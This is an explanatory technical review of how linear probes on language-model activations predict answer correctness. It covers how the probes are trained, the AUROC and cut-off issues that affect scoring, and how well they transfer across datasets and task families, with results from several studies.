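# How many and how varied the training datasets must be for hidden-state correctness probes to transfer

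## What is a correctness probe, and what counts as transfer?

A correctness probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activations of a large language model and predicts whether the model's answer to a question is right. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers want such probes because the wording of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia as fluently as it states facts. Other checks, such as sampling many answers to the same question and measuring how far they agree, multiply the computation needed for each query, while a probe needs one run of the model and one short calculation.

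A probe trained on one set of questions often fails on another. Researchers have therefore trained probes on a mixture of source datasets and tested them on a target dataset outside the mixture, but they have reached different conclusions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained on more than 40 datasets and took the result as a sign that a model may contain a single boundary between true and false. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained on six at a time and concluded that different tasks have separate and irreconcilable boundaries. Comparing these results requires checking how each team built its probe and what it counted as an unseen dataset.

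### Building the probe

The training data for a correctness probe starts with a list of questions and reference answers. In the usual procedure, which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) set out formally in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, researchers put each question to the model, compare its response with the reference answer, and label it 1 if correct and 0 if wrong (some papers use +1 and −1). Orgad, Toker and colleagues dropped the questions that the model refused to answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) counted "I don't know" responses as wrong, and these fell at the far negative end of their probe's scores.

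The comparison can be a string match or a judgement by another language model. String matching takes little compute, but *DRIFT* (2026) rejects it as unreliable and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader. The grader's prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

A correctness probe takes a model's activations as input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long vector, which it passes through a stack of layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models that Azizian and colleagues studied, the vector has 3,584 entries and there are 28 layers. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of each layer, attention and a feed-forward network, which each add a vector to the token's representation. The running total is called the residual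 stream, and most correctness probes use its value at one layer and one token. Liu and colleagues instead used the outputs of attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. They selected the most informative of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA2-7b-chat (32 layers with 32 heads each) and joined their outputs into one longer vector.

The experimenter has to choose which layer and which token to probe. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers did poorly and that the best layer was usually in the second half of the model. The most common choice of token is the last one in the answer, because attention lets it draw on everything before it, as *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) notes. Orgad and colleagues preferred the token that states the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Finding that token takes an extra step, for which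 they used another language model.

What remains is to fit a classifier to the stored vectors and their labels. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The weights form a vector θ, the probe direction, and the score is θ·h + b. Logistic regression, the standard method, chooses θ and b to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

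where yᵢ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first term charges for scores on the wrong side of zero. A correct answer with a score of 3 costs about 0.05, one with a score of 0 costs 0.69, and one with a score of −3 costs 3.05. The second term keeps the weights small, which matters because 3,584 entries offer many accidental ways to separate a few hundred training answers. The constant λ sets the strength of that restraint; Azizian and colleagues tuned it by cross-validation on the training data.

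The other standard probe involves no minimisation at all. It averages the activations of the correct answers (μ_true), averages those of the wrong answers (μ_false), and takes the difference as its direction:

w = μ_true − μ_false

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues score a new activation by measuring how far it lies along this direction from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

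Suppose activations had only two entries, with averages of (4, 1) for correct answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The difference between the averages gives the direction (3, −1), and their midpoint is (2.5, 1.5). A new activation (4, 2) scores about 1.26, which puts it on the side of the correct answers. This is the mean-difference probe, which Liu and colleagues call "mass mean".

Logistic regression can draw a sharper boundary because it adjusts every weight to the training examples. But this also lets it fit quirks of the training dataset, so Liu and colleagues expected the mean-difference probe to overfit less. Cho and colleagues add that an average is easier to estimate than a separating boundary, so the mean-difference probe can do well with few labels.

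### Scoring the probe

Most of this literature reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75.

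Accuracy also depends on a cut-off. If scores above 0.5 count as predictions of "correct", this probe labels three of the four answers correctly; with a cut-off of 0.65, it labels only two correctly. If all four scores were halved, as could happen when the activations come from an unfamiliar dataset, their order would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.75. But every score would fall below 0.5, so the probe would label all four answers "incorrect". A probe can therefore transfer well as a ranking and still be useless as a yes-or-no detector until someone resets the cut-off. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on medical tests, points out that a suitable cut-off depends on the consequences of the two kinds of error and on the expected share of cases in the target population. That share may be unknown for a new domain of questions.

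AUROC is useful because a probe cannot raise it just by exploiting how often the model is right. The models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested answered between 10.7% and 44.3% of the questions in GSM8K (school-level word problems) correctly, against 45.8% to 80.3% in a dataset about which country a city belongs to. A probe that always predicted "correct" would have accuracy equal to these rates, so it would appear better on the cities than on the word problems, but its AUROC would be 0.5 on both. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites varying correctness rates as its reason for also using AUROC.

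Not every paper follows this convention. Liu and colleagues report accuracy rather than AUROC, at about 70% on unseen task families. In their transfer experiments, Orgad and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so no score can fall below 0.5, and a probe that ranks the answers in a new dataset backwards counts as a success. This rule works for testing whether a direction carries any information about correctness, but a user who does not know that the ranking has flipped would trust the wrong answers.

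### Three grades of test

A task family is a group of datasets with the same kind of task, such as trivia recall, arithmetic or summarisation. A transfer test is harder when the probe was trained on less of the target's task family. Liu and colleagues ran tests at all three levels of difficulty on the same eight target datasets, including TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions.

| What is new to the probe | Training mixture when the target is TriviaQA | Name in Liu and colleagues |
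|---|---|---|
| Only the individual questions | Includes other questions from TriviaQA | In-domain |
| The dataset | No TriviaQA, but other short-answer recall datasets such as Natural Questions | Cross-domain |
| The whole task family | No short-answer recall dataset of any kind | Cross-task |

Probes do well on new questions from the dataset they were trained on. Cho and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across eleven models on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around popular misconceptions, with separate questions for training and testing. We can't tell from such scores whether a probe has found something about correctness in general or only something about TruthfulQA. "Out-of-domain" usually means that the training mixture excludes the target dataset, but the mixture may still include a very similar one.

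Which family a dataset belongs to is partly a matter of judgement. Azizian and colleagues describe TriviaQA as a reading-comprehension dataset because their version supplies a passage with each question. But their results on it resemble those for the factual-recall datasets, and they group it with them.

A common way to test on new datasets is leave-one-dataset-out, which means training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each has been the test set. The method is also used outside language model research. *Beyond the Fold* (2026), a paper on automatic recognition of facial movements, recommends it as stricter than splitting a single dataset, partly because the score doesn't depend on a random split. Azizian and colleagues applied leave-one-dataset-out to seven datasets, training on six each time.

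A leave-one-dataset-out average can combine easy tests with hard ones. When Azizian and colleagues held out GSM8K, the training pool still contained SVAMP, another arithmetic dataset, but when they held out BioASQ, no other biology dataset remained. The seven results are best read separately, because the pool contained six datasets each time and that number is a poor measure of how much the held-out dataset differed from them.

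Testing a probe on a dataset that was in its training pool does not measure transfer, however many datasets the pool contains. Azizian and colleagues also fitted one probe to all seven datasets and tested it on each. That shows whether a single direction can work for many kinds of question at once, but the probe has already seen graded answers from every dataset on which it is tested.

Data from the target dataset can also influence a probe through the choice of settings. Orgad and colleagues picked the best layer and token for each target dataset, then trained probes from the other datasets at that position, so getting their transfer scores required some graded answers from the target. Liu and colleagues tuned their settings only on the training tasks. Azizian and colleagues tested one of their more elaborate probes with settings chosen on the target and with settings chosen on the source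 datasets, and neither version scored as high as a linear probe trained on the target.

### Own answers and supplied answers

The design described so far uses own answers, which the model writes and a grader marks afterwards. The other common design uses supplied answers. The experimenter gives the model a question with a ready-made right or wrong answer and records the activation as the model processes the text. To create wrong answers, Liu and colleagues took wrong options from multiple-choice questions, had GPT-4-turbo write convincing falsehoods for datasets such as TriviaQA, and swapped attributes in a dataset of generated descriptions.

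Supplied answers give the experimenter more control. Cho and colleagues pair a correct and an incorrect answer to the same TruthfulQA question, which holds topic and difficulty constant. If the model instead generates one answer per question, a probe can score well just by recognising hard questions. But a deployed detector has to judge the model's own answers, and Cho and colleagues say that their setting "is not the deployment setting". The choice between supplied and generated answers can change the conclusions about transfer. Some designs use both. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs a correct answer with a wrong one from the model's own generations if there is one, and otherwise from the remaining answer options.

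Probes on a model's own answers also differ in which token's activation they use. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use the last token of the question, before the model starts answering, so their probe predicts whether the answer will be right. Orgad and colleagues object to probing this early because the probe must give every answer to the same question the same score. Their own results show that early probing is still informative. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the token carrying the answer.

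A probe can also predict correctness partway through a response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the hidden states over the prompt and the opening tokens of the response. Among 412 responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, the probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of those responses were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise.

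### Why the number of datasets matters

Fitting a probe takes little compute. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did it in less than three minutes on a CPU, after using about 160 GPU hours, mostly to collect activations. Most of the effort goes into the source datasets. Each one needs questions with reference answers, a run of the model over all of them, and a reliable grader. It also needs a fair number of both right and wrong answers, since a model that answers 98% of 1,000 questions correctly leaves only 20 mistakes to learn from. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose datasets of moderate difficulty to get enough of both.

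Much of this work must be repeated for each new model, because the labels describe one model's answers and the probe fits one model's activations. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on GPT-2 and applied it to the larger GPT-2-Medium, where it scored 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself. Probes transferred between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B scored at or below chance.

Users ask about tax law, plumbing and their own source code, and no benchmark covers everything they ask. Liu and colleagues gave most weight to their cross-task results because they thought these best reflected whether a probe would work "in the wild". If a dozen well-chosen datasets were enough to train a probe that did, a developer could grade each model's answers to them once and use the probe on any question. If every domain needs its own graded examples, the probe will be least reliable on the kinds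 of questions the developer didn't include.

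## How well does a probe trained on one dataset work on others?

Training on several datasets is worthwhile only if a probe trained on one does poorly on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of a wide variety of question-answering datasets and found that they usually failed to generalise to the others. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, instead trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree in meaning, which requires no reference answers. They reported that these probes transferred better to new tasks than probes trained on correctness. Later studies tested particular pairs of datasets, always using the models' own answers, and found good transfer between some pairs.

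### From trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained mean-difference probes on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then tested them on five other datasets. Three ask for facts, as TriviaQA does: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two test arithmetic, a task family absent from the probes' training data. One contains simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and the other is GSM8K. The probes used only the question, and their AUROCs were as follows:

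| Model | TriviaQA, new questions | Cities | Birth years | Olympic medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
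| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For five of the six models, the probe did better on cities than on new questions from its own source dataset. This can happen because AUROC also depends on how easy the target dataset is. If a model knows large cities but not villages, its right and wrong answers may be easy to tell apart. To see how much a probe loses in transfer, we need to compare it with a probe trained on the target dataset.

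Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make this comparison using yes-or-no accuracy, with the cut-off chosen on the training data. Probes trained on the cities reached accuracies of 0.71 to 0.81, against 0.50 to 0.80 for probes trained on TriviaQA. These figures seem to weight right and wrong answers equally, since the TriviaQA probes score about 0.50 on GSM8K for every model, even Mistral 7B, which solved only 10.7% of the problems. Much of the loss on cities comes from the cut-off. The TriviaQA probe for Ministral 8B ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy was 0.500, no better than guessing. A few graded city answers might have been enough to correct the cut-off.

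The Olympic medals dataset was the hardest factual dataset to transfer to. But even probes trained on it scored poorly on its questions, often lower than any other dataset's probes scored on their own, so poor transfer only partly explains the low scores.

A high score on the source dataset does not reliably predict transfer. For comparison, the team trained a classifier on the text of the questions alone, using OpenAI embeddings. On new TriviaQA questions, it beat the probe for five of the six models, with AUROCs of 0.759 to 0.852 across all six. Its AUROCs fell to between 0.663 and 0.710 on cities, and it was mostly worse than guessing on the sums. It had presumably learned which kinds of trivia question a model gets wrong, which helps little with sums. The probe, which reads the model's own hidden state, transferred better.

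TriviaQA also seems to be an unusually good dataset to train on. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on each of the other datasets, those trained on cities and birth years transferred well only some of the time, and TriviaQA gave the best transfer overall. They suggest that its wide range of topics leaves fewer quirks for a probe to exploit. Liu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, by contrast, used TruthfulQA for their single-dataset probes. Transfer also depends on the model. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, transferred well between more pairs of datasets than probes on any other.

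Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each of seven datasets, using hidden states from the end of the model's answer. They then tested each probe on all seven, which gives 42 transfers from one dataset to another. Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all contain general factual questions, but poorly between these three and either BioASQ (biology) or the two arithmetic datasets, GSM8K and SVAMP. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at two layers and two token positions. Transfer also tended to be better between datasets whose probe directions were more alike.

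Probes trained on general knowledge did not transfer to BioASQ, whose questions ask for facts in a specialist field. This is a reason not to treat "factual recall" as a single category. City locations and birth years are also narrow topics, but they are typical of trivia quizzes.

### From trivia to arithmetic, and from logic to maths

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probes scored between 0.782 and 0.858 on simple sums, so arithmetic itself can't be what keeps them from transferring to GSM8K. This fits badly with the paper's conclusion, drawn from the GSM8K scores, that factual correctness and arithmetic correctness may be distinct directions inside the model.

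The number of steps may explain the difference better. A model can answer a trivia question or a short sum almost at once, while a word problem takes several steps, and these probes read the activations before the model has taken any of them. The prompts also did not specifically encourage step-by-step reasoning. But timing is only part of the explanation, because probes trained on GSM8K itself reached accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67 when reading the same point in the question. Some information about success was therefore available before the model began to answer, and the trivia probes missed it.

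The trivia probes did poorly on GSM8K partly because the team had chosen each model's layer by its performance on TriviaQA. With the layer that worked best on GSM8K, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.548 to 0.678, and the score for Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.499 to 0.625. But finding that layer requires graded answers from GSM8K, so these higher scores don't show how the probes would do on an entirely new dataset. Probing at the end of the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Azizian and colleagues did this and still found that probes did not transfer between the arithmetic and factual datasets.

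A probe can transfer to GSM8K from a more similar dataset. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning, often reaching several provisional answers before settling on one. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the provisional answer in each piece. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece. The probe was either linear or had one small hidden layer, and the linear version was often good enough.

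They trained probes on two maths datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. A further target was AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians. The results for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, were:

| Source dataset | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
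| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes lost almost nothing when transferred between GSM8K and MATH. The KnowLogic probe had seen no maths dataset, but it scored 0.77 on GSM8K, far above the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. This comparison is loose, because the models differ and Zhang and colleagues read the activations after the model had done some working. The MATH probe scored only 0.63 on KnowLogic, but the probe trained on KnowLogic scored just 0.67 there, a difference of 0.04.

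The AIME column is less reliable because the test set had only 30 problems. These yielded 323 provisional answers, but answers to the same problem are likely to be right or wrong together.

Other models gave different results for the same pairs. Probes trained on KnowLogic and tested on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.83 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.61 for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size. QwQ-32B was also an exception within maths. Its MATH probe reached 0.55 on GSM8K, although its KnowLogic probe reached 0.81 on MATH. A result for a pair of datasets in one model may therefore not hold in another, even a closely related one.

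Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a probe assigns and the share of answers that are correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the MATH probe had an error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.04 on GSM8K, but 0.28 on AIME. About 77% of the provisional answers in the MATH training data were correct, compared with 35% in the AIME training data. A probe trained on mostly correct answers would tend to overestimate the probability that an answer is correct on a harder exam.

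### Law, finance, morals and code

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) covers the widest spread of domains. Earlier work, based on general-knowledge questions, claimed that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are enough to predict when the model will give a false answer. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether a classifier built on such neurons in one domain works in another.

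Their classifier differs from a standard correctness probe in its input. For each neuron j it uses

a_j · ‖w_j‖

where a_j is the neuron's activation and ‖w_j‖ is the length of the weight vector through which the neuron feeds into the residual stream. A neuron thus counts for more if it is strongly active and has a large effect downstream. This gives more than 300,000 numbers per answer. Logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero then picks out a small group of neurons.

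The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of six domains and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each domain represents a different task family, so every transfer is to an unseen family as well as an unseen dataset. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models.

| Source domain | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (TriviaQA) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
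| Legal (court holdings) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial (sentiment of news) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (school exams) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral (everyday judgements) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code (security flaws) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average score is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Code lowers both averages, because even a classifier trained on code barely worked on code, which left little to transfer. Without code, the averages are about 0.82 and 0.59, so the gap is no smaller. All five models had a gap of at least 0.16. The gap did not shrink steadily with model size, but the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so this is limited evidence about larger ones.

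Law and science are the exception. Transfer between them averaged 0.698 and 0.722, and reached 0.873 and 0.845 in Mistral 7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains call for structured logical reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that these are the only two of the six datasets that ask the model to choose from a list of written-out answers, so the classifier may have learned to detect signs of a hesitant choice between options. Testing it on open-ended legal and scientific questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

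Some transfer scores were well below 0.5. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it ranked wrong answers above right ones most of the time. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the same neurons signal error in one domain and correctness in another. However, the test sets were small, with 26 to 264 answers each. With 26 answers, half of them wrong, a useless classifier will often score at least 0.1 above or below 0.5 by chance. A score as low as 0.210 is harder to explain by chance, but it is also one of the most extreme of many results.

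The input may make transfer look worse than it would for an ordinary probe. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and at most 1,000 examples, many small groups of neurons can fit the training data about equally well. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons selected by either version were selected by both. The choice of neurons is therefore partly arbitrary even within a domain, and 0.563 is not a reliable estimate of transfer for probes on the residual stream.

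### Which pairs transfer

These studies suggest that probes transfer between datasets of short general-knowledge questions, and between maths datasets when the model reasons in writing. They provide evidence against transfer from trivia to word problems, between general knowledge and biology, and from general knowledge to law, finance or moral judgement. The evidence is less clear for transfer between logic puzzles and maths, where the result depends heavily on the model, and between law and science, where the shared format may explain the transfer.

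Subject matter only partly explains how well a probe transfers. Trivia probes worked on simple sums in all six models, presumably because in both tasks a model either has the answer straight away or doesn't. A small change of form, however, can make a probe less accurate even on familiar material. Azizian and colleagues cite an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) on supplied statements, in which accuracy dropped by roughly 20% when the test statements contained negations. It therefore makes sense to choose sources for a training mixture that match the intended use in how the model arrives at its answers and what form they take, as well as in subject matter.

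### What a mixture has to beat

Some scores predict correctness without any graded answers. If one of them does as well as a transferred probe, the labels for that probe were wasted. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose such a score, called HeadEntropy. For each token, an attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the tokens so far. HeadEntropy measures how widely the head spreads them:

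spread = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the weight on token i. A head that puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another has a spread of 0.18, and a head that divides its weight equally among four tokens has a spread of 0.75. The method averages this over tokens and over all heads, and takes a wide spread as a sign that the answer is wrong.

Ostmeier and colleagues reason that the spread also measures how easily a head's attention weights would shift if its inputs changed a little. They argue that a correct answer depends on attention patterns that have already stabilized during training. They checked this on versions of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, saved during its training. The spread fell slightly on the trivia questions that the model was learning, relative to the other questions.

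HeadEntropy reached an average AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets, which covered trivia, questions over several passages, medical exams, fact-checking and maths. Other label-free scores had lower averages: 0.685 for another attention-based score, 0.655 for asking the model how confident it was, and 0.646 for the uncertainty in its choice of each token.

Ostmeier and colleagues report conflicting figures for a hidden-state probe trained on one dataset and tested on another. One figure is 0.739, which would tie the label-free score. But an appendix gives the transferred hidden-state probe only 0.62, and gives 0.74 to a transferred probe trained on the attention spreads. The main text also says hidden-state probes score 0.868 on their own dataset and lose 0.299 when transferred, which would leave them near 0.57. The 0.739 probably belongs to the attention probe. If so, the label-free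 score beat the transferred hidden-state probe by about 0.12. On either reading, training on graded answers from another dataset gave almost no improvement over the label-free score, while training on graded answers from the target dataset improved on it by about 0.13.

The scores behind the average vary widely between models. HeadEntropy scored 0.80 to 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, the one model that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Ostmeier and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possible cause is the 768-token limit on responses. They removed responses that hit this limit from the training data but kept them in the test data, and a response that breaks off before the answer is both wrong and easy to recognise. Models that reason at length would hit the limit more often, which could inflate their scores.

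On Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty in the model's choice of tokens, which also needs no labels, was a much better guide, at 0.723. Each of these five models therefore had some label-free score that averaged above 0.7, although a developer would need a few graded answers to identify it. A probe trained on a mixture of datasets has to beat that score on datasets it has never seen, and most transfers from a single dataset to a new task family did not.

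## What happened when training grew from one task to fourteen?

The transfers described so far used probes trained on a single dataset. In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained probes on up to 41 datasets at once and tested them on eight datasets from task families outside the training mixture. They used three models from 2023: the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the base version of Mistral 7B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. The probes judged answers supplied to the models, not answers the models generated.

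### The 49 datasets

The idea came from instruction tuning, in which developers train a language model on many kinds of task so that it handles new ones better. Liu and colleagues hoped that a probe trained on similarly varied data would not rely on the quirks of any one dataset. They collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 tasks.

Fourteen of these tasks, with 41 datasets, made up the training mixture. Some ask for a judgement about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whom a pronoun refers to. Others involve reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions without a passage, questions that need several steps, true-or-false statements, or turning a table of facts into prose. The three remaining tasks were for testing:

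- short-answer recall: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ (science exam questions)
- summarisation of news: XSum and CNN Daily Mail
- sentence completion: Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA, which all offer a list of possible continuations

The count of 41 training datasets is generous, since the paper's appendix lists 35 separately named ones. The total comes to 41 if the easy and hard halves of ARC, a multiple-choice collection, are counted separately, as are the six topics of one true-or-false collection. The number of tasks also depends on how they are grouped. Three of the fourteen are forms of reading comprehension, while a task called "Other" combines TruthfulQA with arithmetic.

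The test tasks differed in how new they were to the probe. The training mixture contained long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which the team made by having GPT-4 rewrite each short answer, right or wrong, as a full sentence. The probe had therefore trained on the same kind of question as in these two test tasks, though not with short answers. Sentence completion, like several training datasets, required a choice from listed options. Summarisation was probably the least familiar task, since the most similar training task was turning tables into prose.

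### How the probe's input was chosen

Each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B outputs a vector of 128 numbers at the last token. Using all of them would give the probe more than 130,000 inputs, most of them probably irrelevant, so Liu and colleagues selected heads in four steps:

1. They trained a separate preliminary probe on each head, using the pooled examples from all the training datasets.
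2. They measured the accuracy of all 1,024 probes on the 100 validation examples of each training dataset.
3. For each dataset, they kept the one or few heads with the highest accuracy, and removed duplicates.
4. They joined the outputs of the remaining heads into one vector and trained the final probe on it.

With 41 datasets and one head for each, the final vector has at most 5,248 entries. The team also tried keeping only the 64 entries with the largest weights in each head. One or two heads per dataset usually worked best, and adding more lowered accuracy slightly.

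With training mixtures of 4, 8 and 12 datasets, probes on attention heads beat probes on the residual stream by at least 3 percentage points on unseen tasks. The main results may therefore be somewhat better than the more common residual-stream probe would achieve with the same mixture.

Selecting heads with many datasets may also help exclude those whose probes reverse on other datasets, a problem that a single dataset can hide. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes ranked negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, but scores on the source dataset could not reveal it because they were high throughout. Liu and colleagues fit each head's preliminary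 probe to all the training datasets at once, so a head in which the sign flips between datasets should do poorly on some of them.

### From TruthfulQA alone to 41 datasets

As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone. Logistic regression reached an accuracy of 82.28% on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.44% on the eight target datasets, where guessing would give 50%. The mean-difference probe fell from 77.08% to 50.71%.

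They then trained on the full mixture in the three settings introduced earlier. The table gives the percentage accuracy of logistic regression on Llama 2 7B.

| Target dataset | TruthfulQA only | 14 other tasks | Related datasets added | Target itself added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.40 | 63.90 | 64.66 | 67.34 |
| TriviaQA | 54.70 | 71.36 | 71.48 | 74.50 |
| SciQ | 51.25 | 76.90 | 79.45 | 82.80 |
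| XSum | 58.06 | 63.98 | 65.64 | 90.20 |
| CNN Daily Mail | 52.30 | 80.66 | 85.34 | 95.88 |
| Story Cloze | 62.26 | 70.71 | 68.79 | 72.98 |
| HellaSwag | 50.02 | 64.40 | 67.06 | 73.80 |
| CoPA | 46.50 | 62.00 | 68.50 | 75.00 |
| Average | 54.44 | 69.24 | 71.36 | 79.06 |

Replacing TruthfulQA with the mixture raised accuracy on all eight targets, by 14.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 3.5 points on Natural Questions to 28.4 on CNN Daily Mail. Natural Questions had little room to improve, since even a probe trained on it reached only 67.34%.

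TruthfulQA may be a poor starting point for this comparison. The gain from the mixture might have been smaller over a single dataset that transfers better, as TriviaQA did for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

Part of the improvement could also come from the cut-off. As the paper defines them, its probes classify an answer as correct when θ·h is at least zero, with no adjustable constant. The mean-difference probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 49.56% and 53.06% on all eight targets, and exactly 50.00% on CoPA. A probe that put nearly every answer on the same side of zero would score like this even if it ranked the answers well, so near-chance accuracy alone can't establish Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the TruthfulQA probe held no information about truth. A varied mixture may have improved the probe's direction, the placement of its zero point, or both. AUROCs for the same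 probes would separate the two effects.

The probe trained on the full mixture had a smaller advantage over asking the model directly than over the TruthfulQA probe. The team gave the model each question and answer and asked whether the answer was correct or wrong, allowing only those two replies. For most targets, the prompt included five worked examples from another dataset. This method averaged 64.76% on the eight targets, 10 points above the TruthfulQA probe and 4.5 below logistic regression on the full mixture. On SciQ and XSum, it scored higher than logistic regression. A simpler baseline, which used the probability the model assigned to the answer, averaged 60.92%.

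The mean-difference probe averaged 70.47% on unseen tasks and beat asking the model on all eight targets. Its average was 1.2 points higher than logistic regression's, but it was 11.8 points ahead on XSum and 9.3 points behind on CNN Daily Mail, even though both are news summarisation tasks. Without XSum, logistic regression would have the slightly higher average.

Liu and colleagues got their best result, an average of 77.67% on unseen tasks, by fine-tuning all of Llama 2's weights on the same mixture to judge whether an answer was correct. Fine-tuning changes the activations the probe was meant to read, but the score is still a useful reference. The examples from other tasks evidently contained information about judging the eight target tasks that a linear probe on selected heads did not capture.

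### Related datasets and the target itself

Adding related datasets to the mixture helped much less than adding the target dataset itself. When the target was TriviaQA, for example, the related datasets were Natural Questions and SciQ. Across the eight targets, adding related datasets raised logistic regression's average from 69.24% to 71.36%, a gain of 2.1 points. Adding the target's own training examples raised it another 7.7 points, to 79.06%. This last step also added datasets from the other test tasks, bringing the mixture to all 49 datasets, but the target's own examples probably account for most of the increase.

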